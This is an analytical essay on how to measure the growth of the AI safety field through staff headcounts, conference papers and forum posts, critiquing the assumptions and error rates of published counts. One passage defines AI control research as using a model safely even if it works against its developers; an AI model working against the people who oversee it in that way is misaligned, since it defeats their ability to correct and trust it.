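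For a staff series, the best founding date to use is the date of the first full-time hire, because before that there are no staff to count. Registration dates are easier to find and more consistent, but a founder may register a charity long before hiring anyone, or hire people through a university before registering. Mixing types of date is worse than using any one of them throughout. If university groups enter at their first informal meeting and nonprofits at their public launch, a shift from one type of organization to the other will look like a change in growth.

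Safety teams inside companies need their own founding and closure dates. DeepMind was founded in 2010 as an AI company, and McAleese's table counts its safety staff from that year, but the count should start when DeepMind first employed someone to work full-time on safety. A company can also close a safety team and keep operating. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* reports that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. The Superalignment team had about 20 people at one point, yet the technical row for OpenAI in McAleese's table shows 15 FTEs from 2016 onward and doesn't reflect either team opening or closing.

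Renamings and spin-offs can make existing groups look new in the data. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and McAleese correctly keeps it as one row dated 2023. METR, which tests what AI models can do, began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. McAleese dates it to 2023, which is right for the organization but a year late for the people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from technical research to advocacy, so the technical table lists it as closed in 2024 and the non-technical table lists it as founded that year. Counting from both tables therefore gives a closure and a founding, although the same organization continued with different work. In a merger, the compiler should end both old rows, start a new one and record where the staff came from.

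### The constant-size assumption

The largest error in the staff series arises because McAleese used a single headcount for each organization in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind had an estimated 30 safety staff in 2025, so the series also lists 30 for 2010, when the company had just started. Those 30 make up more than half of the 50 FTEs listed for the whole technical field in 2010.

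An invented example shows how this moves the date of growth. Organization A is an AI company founded in 2015 that barely works on safety until 2023. B is a nonprofit founded in 2017 that grows fast and then levels off. C is a lab founded in 2021 that does most of its hiring after 2023. Someone compiling the data in 2025 sees only their current sizes of 31, 17 and 41.

| Year | True staff of A, B and C | True total | Total at constant size | Total with linear growth from one person |
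|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2, –, – | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3, 3, – | 6 | 48 | 8 |
| 2019 | 4, 12, – | 16 | 48 | 18 |
| 2021 | 6, 16, 5 | 27 | 89 | 29 |
| 2023 | 12, 17, 12 | 41 | 89 | 59 |
| 2025 | 31, 17, 41 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

More than half of the staff actually arrived after 2023. Assuming each organization has a constant size makes the field take its biggest jump by 2021 and then stop growing, because every organization enters at full size and nobody founds another one. Assuming linear growth gets the early years roughly right but puts the acceleration after 2021, two years too early. All three series end at the same total, so checking that total against reality would not reveal the timing errors.

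The same thing happens with McAleese's real table. A LessWrong commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people then did research on existential risk from AI, and asked where the estimate of about 50 came from. McAleese agreed it was too high, blamed the constant-size assumption, and suggested that each organization might instead start with one person and grow linearly. Applying that suggestion to the table gives these totals (organizations founded in 2025 enter at their listed size):

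| Assumption | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth, 2020–2022 | Growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 56 | 154 | 386 | 604 | 58% a year | 16% a year |
| Linear growth from one person | 25 | 80 | 158 | 604 | 41% a year | 56% a year |

Estimated staff growth slows sharply after 2022 if we assume each organization's size stayed constant, but speeds up if we assume each grew linearly. Founding dates and current headcounts alone therefore can't establish whether the field grew faster after ChatGPT.

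The linear total for 2015 fits the commenter's memory of at most 30 people. For 2022, McAleese estimated that year that there were about 300, nearly twice the linear total and well below the constant-size one. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate also included independent researchers, most of whom are missing from the later table. But it suggests that many organizations grew quickly at first, as McAleese warned when proposing the linear model. The true 2022 total is probably between the two rows, which is too wide a range to tell whether growth sped up.

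The number of organizations doesn't depend on any of this, so it is the safer series for dating change. However, it gives a one-person project the same weight as a 50-person institute.

### Organizations that closed

A list made today tends to leave out organizations that have closed, and this survivorship bias makes the field look smaller in the past than it was. Suppose a field always has 100 organizations, and every year 10 of them close and 10 others open. Someone who lists only the survivors in 2025 will count 100 for that year, 90 for 2024, 81 for 2023 and 35 for 2015. The list will show growth of 11% a year even though the field stayed the same size.

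If the closure rate is steady and the list misses every closed organization,

true growth = (1 + measured growth) × (1 − closure rate) − 1

With measured growth of 24% a year and a closure rate of 5%, true growth would be about 18%.

McAleese's technical table includes three closures: MIRI's technical work, the Future of Humanity Institute and a research group at New York University. All three date from 2024, the year before the list. If even 5% of the listed organizations had closed each year since 2010, there would have been about ten closures by the end of 2023. It seems more likely that earlier closures are missing than that the field was unusually stable while money was plentiful. The non-technical table has no column for closures.

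Some organizations also stop doing research without formally closing. Ought, a nonprofit that started out doing alignment research, sold its main product to a new company, Elicit, in September 2023 and transferred most of its staff there. Ought still exists and gives away money, and neither it nor Elicit is in McAleese's tables. A list based on registrations would show Ought as active throughout, while a staff series would treat its research as ending when the researchers moved.

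Even a correct closure date may come long after an organization began to decline. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. McAleese's series keeps it at 10 FTEs until it closed, then drops it to zero. An event study of 2024 would therefore show a loss of 10 FTEs, even though most of the decline happened earlier and some of the staff stayed in the field by moving to other safety organizations.

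Survivorship bias makes early totals too low, and the constant-size assumption makes them too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and correcting only one can make the series less accurate.

### Upward revisions

Another LessWrong commenter compared McAleese's two datasets and noticed that the newer one had far more people for the same past years. For 2016, the older dataset had fewer than 50 technical researchers and the newer one more than 100. The commenter suggested that at each update, the compiler discovers organizations that had already been working on safety for years and adds them to the counts for past years as well as the current one. If so, the latest count is also missing organizations that the compiler will find later. Judging by the past revisions, the commenter thought the 2025 figure might be too low "by a factor of 50-100%", which would put the true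 number of technical FTEs between about 900 and 1,200.

McAleese attributed the revisions partly to the new list's additional organizations and partly to a change in method. The 2022 version modeled each organization as growing linearly, while the 2025 version held its size constant. The change in method weakens the commenter's estimate, because it raises past totals without implying that anyone is missing now.

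The method for projecting staff can't affect the number of organizations, so that number separates the effect of the change of method from the effect of additions to the list. In 2022, McAleese listed 20 technical organizations, while the 2025 table has 39 that were active in 2022. Some of the additions are professors' research groups and AI security companies, so part of the increase may come from broader criteria for inclusion. The rest is late discovery, which supports the commenter's view that the newest total is too low but doesn't confirm the exact range.

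Late discovery also distorts measured growth between updates. Going from 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025 implies growth of 26% a year, but some of those 604 worked at organizations that existed in 2022 and weren't on that year's list. A fair comparison would apply the 2025 list and inclusion rule to both years, using the staff each organization had in each year. It would also help judge the forecast McAleese made in 2022.

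The newest year is the most undercounted. When one reader thought that the curves were starting to level off in 2025, McAleese replied that it was only September, so organizations founded later in the year weren't included. The missing months explain some of the fall from 15 new organizations in 2024 to 5 in 2025, but at the same pace, the full year would have had only about 7. Young organizations with no publications and a bare website are also hard to find, so later lists will probably add more organizations to 2025 than to 2021.

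### Counts from 2026

No public count from 2026 fully replaces McAleese's. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many company staff work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that estimate as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese's tables list only 105 FTEs across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including 25 at OpenAI.

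Using Olson's number for those companies would raise the total across both tables from about 1,090 to about 1,360. Some of the difference must come from hiring in the six months between the counts, but OpenAI's safety staff surely didn't grow eightfold in that time. Mentat notes that Olson's count has no clear definition of safety work, and it may include people whom McAleese would leave out, so it can't be used to extend the older series.

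In spring 2026, a contractor for MATS, the research fellowship, tried to find every AI safety organization and estimate its headcount and spending. The work showed that double counting is hard to avoid. One funder was listed in a senior position at four organizations, and a charity that pays researchers' living costs also manages expenses for 26 research groups. The results, which MATS planned to publish later in the year, should give a better total for 2026, but a single snapshot can't show when the growth happened.

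The directory *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts its listings into 16 categories, including blogs, newsletters and podcasts, so the number of listings isn't the number of organizations. For dating growth, it is mainly useful as a record of who was active. The first version appeared in 2023, and researchers can use archived copies to find groups that have since disappeared.

### Better yearly figures

Using evidence from each year avoids guessing about the past. The Internet Archive often has dated copies of organizations' public team pages. A compiler can count the staff on the copy closest to 1 July in each year, leaving out board members, advisers and former fellows. Part-time staff count as fractions if the page gives their hours. If a year is missing, interpolating between the counts on either side is much safer than projecting back from the present.

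Team pages can be out of date, and some organizations list affiliates who do no paid work for them. CHAI's website lists people who don't work on safety, according to the researcher who objected to McAleese's figure of 10 and estimated 18 technical FTEs. Every year's page should be judged by the same person or under the same rule, because otherwise a change in how an organization presents its team can look like hiring.

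US tax filings provide a check on staff estimates. Most nonprofits above a modest size file a Form 990 each year, which lists total salaries and the number of people employed at any point during the calendar year. If an organization starts the year with 10 staff, loses 4 and hires 6, it reports 16 employees but ends the year with 12. Turnover therefore inflates the figure, and a growing organization with many short contracts can seem much larger than it is. Dividing total salaries by a typical salary gives a second estimate that is closer to the number of full-time equivalents.

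The forms often become public a year or more after the period they cover. Their employee counts exclude contractors, and a project that operates under another charity appears in that charity's filing. British companies, including many charities, report their average number of employees in their annual accounts, which is closer to the figure needed for a staff series.

Neither source covers safety teams inside universities or AI companies, where many of the field's researchers work. For companies, counting the names on safety papers can give a minimum number of researchers in each year, since it misses people who don't publish. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) uses job postings and employee profiles to estimate how many people in the United States develop AI. A similar series for safety roles could use the dates on postings to show when companies tried to hire, but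 it would need a consistent way to tell safety jobs from ordinary security and product work. Until someone builds one, staff numbers at AI companies are best reported as a range, with the count of published authors as the low estimate and the companies' own figures, where they exist, as the high one.

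## Counting papers

A count of papers includes work by people whom a list of safety organizations leaves out, such as a professor who writes a single paper on chatbot security. Papers also have dates, and most abstracts are public. But no standard catalogue marks which papers are about AI safety, so compilers have to decide. They have used keywords, citations, trained classifiers and, most recently, language models that read every abstract.

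### Keywords

The simplest method is to search for a phrase. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They report 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, including 31 from 2019, 45 from 2022, 86 from 2023 and 198 from 2024. They also describe the 608 as the "most cited" publications. If they selected papers by citations, the counts for the latest years are too low, because new papers have had little time to be cited.

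A phrase search misses papers that don't use the phrase. For example, a paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb might never mention "AI safety". The 198 documents from 2024 are barely half the number of safety papers that a language model found at three conferences that year. Phrase searches also pick up papers that mention AI safety only in passing. And as a label becomes popular, more authors use it.

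Longer lists of keywords cover more of the field. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote separate queries for topics such as safe exploration and reward hacking, and adjusted them until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found a significant rise in publications since 2015. The largest contributor was interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model produces its outputs.

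The 90% figure doesn't measure how many papers the queries missed. The value alignment query required the word "ethics", which would exclude many technical papers on teaching machines human goals. The interpretability queries were much looser, and the most common keywords in their results included two older techniques, decision trees and fuzzy systems. Much of the growth since 2015 may therefore have come from applied work with little connection to the dangers of advanced AI.

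In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. The check removes false matches, but it can't recover papers that contain none of the keywords.

### Citation clusters

Papers on the same topic tend to cite each other, so a computer can sort them into clusters by their citations, and a person can then decide which clusters are about safety. Toner and Acharya (2022) used this method in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and sampling abstracts,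 they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less than 1% of AI research. The clusters on robustness, which is about AI systems that fail in unusual conditions or under attack, had almost no papers before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017.

Clusters capture papers that a keyword search would miss, but they also bring in irrelevant ones. Toner and Acharya estimated that 62% to 96% of the papers in each cluster were relevant, which implies a total of about 12,700 relevant papers. Their appendix gives lower percentages for two clusters, which would reduce the total to about 12,400. The method misses relevant papers scattered across other clusters. It also left out a cluster of 1,268 papers that included Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because that cluster was not mainly technical.

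The bigger problem for dating growth is that clusters change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so nobody can extend the series by adding later years.

A compiler can also start from known safety papers and look for others that cite them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. The author collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, then had Anthropic's Claude models pick out the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about safety. The author expected gaps, especially in 2020 and 2021. The citation rule alone would cause such gaps, because a paper written in 2020 had fewer of the 350 papers to cite than one written in 2025. As a result, the count would rise over time even if the field stayed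 the same size.

### Trained classifiers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown, trained a model to recognize safety articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords and similar patterns, to label more articles roughly, and trained the model on those rough labels. When tested against the staff's labels, the model had a precision of 73.1% (the share of articles it marked as safety that staff had also labelled as safety) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of staff-labelled safety articles that it found).

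Part of the error comes from ambiguity in the concept itself. Two people who labelled the same 256 articles using ETO's definition agreed on only 75% of them.

ETO's deliberately broad definition covers work to make AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. A paper on bias in credit scoring would therefore count. The definition ordinarily excludes research agendas, even one on controlling superhuman AI, and policy papers are less likely to qualify.

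Some of ETO's rules also used the year of publication as a clue. This may help classify individual articles, but it is risky in a model used to measure growth. If a rule makes recent articles more likely to be classified as safety research, some of the measured rise will come from the rule. Classifiers also go out of date quickly, since one trained before "jailbreak" became a common term may miss papers that use it.

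### Language models that read abstracts

A general-purpose language model can apply a written definition without special training. It can use context to distinguish "alignment" with human values from the alignment of two images. However, its classifications depend on how authors present their work. It will miss a safety paper whose abstract doesn't mention that purpose, and may include an ordinary paper whose authors added a sentence about safety.

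Silva and Oduro reduced the second error by using two stages. The first kept doubtful papers, and the second removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, which cut 3,172 papers to 2,182. They repeated both stages on samples, using a model from another developer. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety (or ethics, which the study also covered) was a main goal.

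The looser first-stage series was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final one in every year. Silva and Oduro conclude that the upward trend doesn't depend on how strict the screen was. This is true of the trend's direction, but its growth rate depends heavily on strictness. The final share grew about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025. Adding 1.5 percentage points to the share in both years gives a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, which is only about fourfold.

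### Three large conferences, 2019–2026

The longest yearly series of this kind is the 2026 count of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The AI safety class covers the safety of the most advanced models and the risk that they pursue the wrong goals.

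| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of papers rose slowly until 2023, then nearly tripled in 2024. Authors submit papers months before a conference, so some of the work behind the 2024 jump dates from 2023. The 2026 count will grow once it includes NeurIPS, but safety's share should change less because it is similar at all three conferences.

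The count leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Over eight years, it includes only nine papers on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. The series is therefore better evidence of how far safety research has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the safety field.

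The compilers published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, but their summary gives no error rates. Errors would matter most in the early years. If the model wrongly marked one in every 500 non-safety papers as safety, about 5 of the 9 papers it counted in 2019 would be errors, but only about 22 of the 999 in 2026. The roughly tenfold rise since 2023 is therefore much more reliable than the 111-fold rise since 2019, which is very uncertain.

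Silva and Oduro found almost the same shares at their ten conferences: 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts could share the same mistakes. Their ten conferences include these three, and the two counts use nearly identical sets of four classes and main models from the same DeepSeek family. The Scopus search, a more independent check, also shows a jump in 2024, when the number of documents rose by 130%.

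The two conference counts differ on which safety topic was largest in the early years. In the three-conference count, it was adversarial robustness in 2020–2022, which studies inputs designed to make a model fail. Silva and Oduro put more than half of the safety papers from 2020 under interpretability and understanding. They also classified robustness research on image models as reliability, which could explain the difference. The two counts include only 26 and 34 safety papers for 2020, so a few borderline classifications could change the results.

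### Papers from outside the safety community

For the three conferences, the compilers also searched the full text of each safety paper for links to any of a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders. The share of papers with such a link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, but the data from later years support it. Of the roughly 2,300 papers with readable text, about 600 had links to the known safety community. The share with links fell from about a third before 2026 (about 450 of 1,350) to about a sixth in 2026 (about 150 of 950), even though the community's output grew.

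Some of this fall could be due to the compilers adding new organizations to the list too slowly, which would make the 2026 figure too low. Open Philanthropy, which 120 papers credit, also changed its name to Coefficient Giving, so a search for the old name would miss later acknowledgments that use the new one. No other philanthropic funder appeared in more than 10 papers.

Comparisons between organizations also depend on what counts as a "link". Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. The broader measure includes papers that university researchers led with help from a single DeepMind employee.

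### Why ETO's share stayed near 2%

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles came out across the whole research literature between 2018 and 2023. It also estimates that yearly output grew by 312%, but that safety made up only about 2% of AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, growth of 315% and the same 2% share.

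Timing is part of the explanation, because ETO's series ends in 2023, when safety's share at the three conferences was still only 1.5%. The unchanged 2% is also only weak evidence that the share was flat from year to year, because the two editions overlap in five of their six years and rounding to a whole percent would hide a rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. ETO noted an especially big jump in safety research in 2023.

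Measured growth also depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. Suppose that AI researchers publish 100,000 papers in one year and 240,000 a few years later. Over that period, papers on the safety of advanced AI increase from 100 to 1,000, and papers on robustness, explainability and bias more generally increase from 1,900 to 3,800. A narrow count of only the first group rises from 0.1% to about 0.4% of all AI papers. A broad count of both groups rises from 2,000 to 4,800 papers but stays at 2% of the total.

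The two counts also compare safety with different totals. ETO's total includes AI research from every discipline, such as articles on using AI to read medical scans. The three conferences concentrate on machine learning methods, so new interest among people who build and study language models has a larger effect there.

ETO's newer data include 2024 and still show much slower growth in the two countries that publish the most than at the three conferences, so the later end date can't explain the whole difference. In ETO's broad field, the number of articles with US authors grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, and the number with Chinese authors grew by 365%. The three conferences had 41 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2019. ETO counted 11,829 articles with US authors over those years and put them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

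ETO's editions can't be joined into one series. The 2018–2023 edition attributed 30% of 45,000 articles to US authors, or about 13,500. That total should have risen in the edition covering a period one year later, because US output was growing, but it fell to 11,829. ETO probably changed its data or how it assigns articles to countries. ETO's *Documentation* describes safety labels for OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, that can be used to build a consistent yearly series. The labels come from the same classifier, so the broad definition still applies.

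### Counting preprints

Many safety papers appear on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, months before a conference accepts them, and others never go to a conference. Counting preprints can therefore reveal growth earlier than counting conference papers. *The Guardrail*, a free website, uses a language model to sort new arXiv papers for safety researchers every day, but a historical series is harder to build.

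arXiv has no category for AI safety. Authors choose from categories such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, language and security, and editors sometimes change their choices. A paper on jailbreaks could reasonably go in any of these. If a compiler searches only the artificial intelligence category and authors start to prefer the language one, the count will fall without any change in the research. It is safer to search all of computer science and count a paper once even if it appears in several categories.

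Changes to posting rules can also affect paper counts. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review before authors could post them. Many papers on AI governance are position papers, so a fall in their number after that date could reflect the new rule.

Revisions can make growth appear earlier than it happened. Authors can replace a preprint at any time, and ETO takes the year from the earliest version of an article but the title and abstract from the latest. If someone posted a paper on reward functions in 2019 and rewrote its abstract in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, it would count as a safety paper from 2019. This raises the early totals and makes later growth look smaller. Using the date and abstract of the first version avoids the problem.

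A preprint and its conference version can also be counted as two papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv partly for this reason. Matching titles can miss these duplicates. The titles of 45 safety papers at ICML 2026 changed so much between submission and publication that the papers couldn't be retrieved for the three-conference count. ETO also compares abstracts, reference lists, authors and the permanent identifiers that publishers assign.

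### New names for old work

"Alignment" once appeared in computer science mostly in phrases such as "image alignment" and "word alignment". Safety researchers used it for making an AI system's goals match human intentions. After ChatGPT, it also became a common term for training a chatbot to give answers people prefer, which may have more to do with improving a product than preventing harm. A search for "alignment" would count papers using any of these meanings, and its errors would change from year to year.

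A language model can separate papers on image alignment from the rest, but the line between safety and product quality is much less clear. Still, the changing use of "alignment" can't account for most of the surge. The three-conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training. Even if all of them dated from 2024–2026, removing them would leave 1,656 safety papers in those years, compared with 215 in the previous five years.

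Researchers can also present existing work as safety research. A group that has studied interpretability for ten years may start to mention the dangers of AI in its abstracts because funders and reviewers now care about them. The count of safety papers then rises even though the group is doing the same research as before.

Sometimes the classification rules have the same effect. Silva and Oduro count attacks on image classifiers as reliability research but attacks on language models as safety research. A researcher who moved from one to the other between 2020 and 2025 would appear as a new safety researcher, despite using similar methods for similar reasons. Attacks on chatbots may well matter more for safety, but this growth comes from the rise of language models and can happen without anyone becoming more worried about AI.

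The choice of definition affects how a large share of papers are classified. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro labeled only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. The labels differ partly because terms such as "conservative" reinforcement learning sound like safety but refer to something else.

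One test for relabelling is whether a paper would exist if nobody worried about advanced AI. A compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* called some well-regarded robustness papers borderline because researchers would probably have written them anyway. This test requires guessing at motives, so it is more practical to sample recent safety papers and read their authors' earlier work. If many authors were already publishing similar work that wasn't counted as safety research, relabelling explains part of the rise.

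### AI-assisted writing

Language models make papers faster to write, so recent counts may have grown faster than the research behind them. arXiv gave this as a reason for its 2025 rule on reviews and position papers. Using AI on a paper doesn't make the research less real, though. Silva and Oduro, for example, used Claude to edit and proofread their study.

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 7.4-fold. Total accepted papers grew 1.85-fold, and safety's share of them grew fourfold. If AI-assisted writing helped all authors equally and caused all of the conferences' growth, it would explain only a 1.85-fold increase in safety papers.

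AI might have increased the output of papers more in safety than in other fields, because testing a chatbot with many harmful prompts and writing up the results is easier to automate than an experiment with robots. No public count separates this effect from a real shift of interest. The effect could be larger for preprints, which don't have to pass peer review.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most of the papers in its database are not substantive, but attributes this to academic incentives to publish, which existed long before language models could write papers. A compiler who wants to count useful papers needs to judge quality separately.

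### Correcting a count for errors

Counting AI safety papers starts with a written definition that settles borderline cases such as explainability, bias and attacks on image models. The same definition should apply to every year, so if it changes, the compiler has to reclassify the whole series.

The next step is to check two samples by hand for each year, one from the papers the classifier marked as safety and one from the papers it rejected. The readers should not see the year or the classifier's label, since either could influence them. At least two people should read some of the same papers to find out how often they disagree.

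The two samples give the precision and recall for each year, and the corrected count is

corrected count = papers marked as safety × precision / recall

In this invented example, a conference accepts 5,000 papers in year 1 and 10,000 in year 2:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers marked as safety | 100 | 600 |
| Correct in a sample of 100 marked papers | 60 | 90 |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
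| Estimated correct papers | 60 | 540 |
| Rejected papers | 4,900 | 9,400 |
| Safety papers found in a sample of rejected papers | 2 of 490 | 3 of 470 |
| Estimated missed papers | 20 | 60 |
| Recall | 75% | 90% |
| Corrected count | 80 | 600 |

The uncorrected count grew sixfold, while the corrected count grew 7.5-fold. If precision and recall had been the same in both years, the correction would have scaled both totals equally and left growth at sixfold, so a single error rate for the whole period can't correct a growth rate.

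Precision tends to improve as a topic becomes more common, even if the classifier stays the same. When safety papers are rare, a few papers mislabeled as safety, out of thousands on other topics, can outnumber the real safety papers. Error rates measured on one set of papers are therefore hard to apply to another. Applying ETO's precision and recall to its 45,000 articles would give an estimate of about 41,000 safety articles, but ETO tested its model on articles chosen because they might be about safety. Its precision could be lower among all AI articles, where safety papers are rarer.

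Recall is usually the harder of the two to estimate. In year 1 of the example, the two missed papers in the sample stand for 20 in the whole conference. By chance, the sample could easily have contained none, giving a corrected count of 60 and tenfold growth, or six, giving a count of 120 and fivefold growth. A larger sample would help, but it is more efficient to check many of the rejected papers most likely to be mistakes, such as those with safety-related words in the abstract, and fewer of the rest. The compiler can then scale up each group separately.

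## Counting posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

Paper counts miss much of the early work on AI safety because researchers posted it on internet forums. The oldest of these is LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI. It opened in March 2009 with posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006, according to an EA Forum entry. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also built the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work that opened in 2018. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main discussion site and covers global poverty, animal welfare and the movement's own affairs as well as AI.

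Few journals wanted speculative essays about machines that didn't exist yet, and a forum post could get comments within hours from the few people working on the problem. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, says that in 2017 people learned the field mainly through private conversations with a few researchers. Lightcone built the Alignment Forum to make the core ideas public. The post also says that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. One example is "What Failure Looks Like", an influential essay that the researcher Paul Christiano published only on the Alignment Forum.

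Some of the growth in posts was private discussion becoming public. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that LessWrong had made it more comfortable to publish dialogues that were previously private. A post count would include these as new activity, although the thinking behind them was older.

### What the sites record

LessWrong and the EA Forum both accept queries in GraphQL, a language for requesting particular fields from a server. Issa Rice's *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* (2018) gives a sample query that returns each post's title, author, posting time, score, vote count and comment count. The server accepts only certain filters, so it is usually easier to download everything and sort it afterwards. Some details of the tutorial are now out of date.

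The public download *lesswrong 260509*, from May 2026, is a ready-made alternative. It contains 45,933 posts by 6,581 authors, and 906,338 comments. It has no field for topic tags, so users have to identify the posts about AI from their text.

LessWrong's daily archive (LessWrong, 2025) gives the time of each post to the minute, which allows weekly or even daily counts. But some displayed dates are wrong. The May 2026 download includes a post dated 2005, four years before LessWrong opened, and one EA Forum post is dated 1972. A series should leave out posts dated before the site opened.

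A download also shows the site as it was on the day it was made. Posts their authors had deleted by then are missing, and the votes on a 2012 post include any that readers added in 2025.

### Published counts

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by the LessWrong team, gives the most informative count for the site. It counts posts each month under six core tags, excluding those with negative scores. In 2021, no tag covered more than 30% of posts. In April 2022, the number of AI posts jumped while most other topics held steady, and AI became the dominant topic. Its share was even higher among high-scoring posts.

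So the surge on LessWrong began more than seven months before ChatGPT came out, and ChatGPT can't have started it. The team suggested several causes. That April, Yudkowsky published an essay in which he treated humanity's failure to solve alignment as close to certain, and Google and OpenAI presented two striking new systems, PaLM and DALL-E 2. Training programs such as MATS were also starting to bring in full-time researchers, and the Future Fund had opened two months earlier. A monthly count can't separate the effects of events this close together.

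The jump in posts in April 2022 affects studies that use ChatGPT's release as the dividing line. *From Paperclips to Bombs* compares the themes of 884 LessWrong posts under two AI tags from the year before and the year after the release. The "before" year includes the jump, so anyone who used the same window to measure volume would start from an unusually high baseline.

AI safety's share of posts on the EA Forum began to rise around autumn 2021. AI safety became the most common topic in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released and the pause letter was published, and remained so for the rest of the year. Total posts and comments fell during 2023, though, so part of the higher share could come from people writing less about other topics.

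An earlier count, *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, found roughly equal numbers of posts on each of effective altruism's main causes. Readers pointed out that most AI posts went to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. EA Forum counts are therefore better evidence of what effective altruists discuss than of how much safety research exists. Matt Brooks has since collected all the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and grouped the posts into clusters, which could be used to extend the earlier count.

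None of these analyses gives yearly numbers of AI safety posts across the three sites. To produce them, someone would request every public post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, one month at a time, with its text, author, date, votes, tags and the flag that identifies Alignment Forum posts. They would then remove duplicates and have a language model classify the posts, as has been done for papers. This should give the number of AI safety posts each month, their share of all posts, and the number of people who wrote them.

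### When the platform changes

LessWrong was in decline while AI safety was growing elsewhere. Yudkowsky turned to other work around 2013, and the writer Scott Alexander moved to a personal blog. An old analysis on LessWrong showed participation steadily declining in the site's discussion section. Meanwhile, the number of technical safety organizations in McAleese's table more than doubled between 2015 and 2017.

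LessWrong relaunched in late 2017 with new software and a full-time team. Lightcone puts activity in 2024 at four to five times the 2017 level, but only about twice the old site's peak. The old peak was therefore about 2 to 2.5 times the 2017 level, and growth up to that level was recovery. Someone who started the series in 2017 could easily miss this and credit the whole rise to the large grants Open Philanthropy began making that year.

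It is also unclear how much the relaunch affected activity at first. *History of LessWrong*, a 2018 post by a user, charted the site's activity, and one reader was surprised by how little had changed. A member of the team replied that the launch showed up clearly in several measures but agreed that it had little effect on comments.

Every post on the Alignment Forum is also a LessWrong post, so adding the two sites' counts would produce a jump in 2018 even if nobody wrote anything extra. Authors also often post the same text on LessWrong and the EA Forum. For example, one weekly summary from October 2022 appeared on both in the same minute. Matching titles, authors and dates catches most of these copies.

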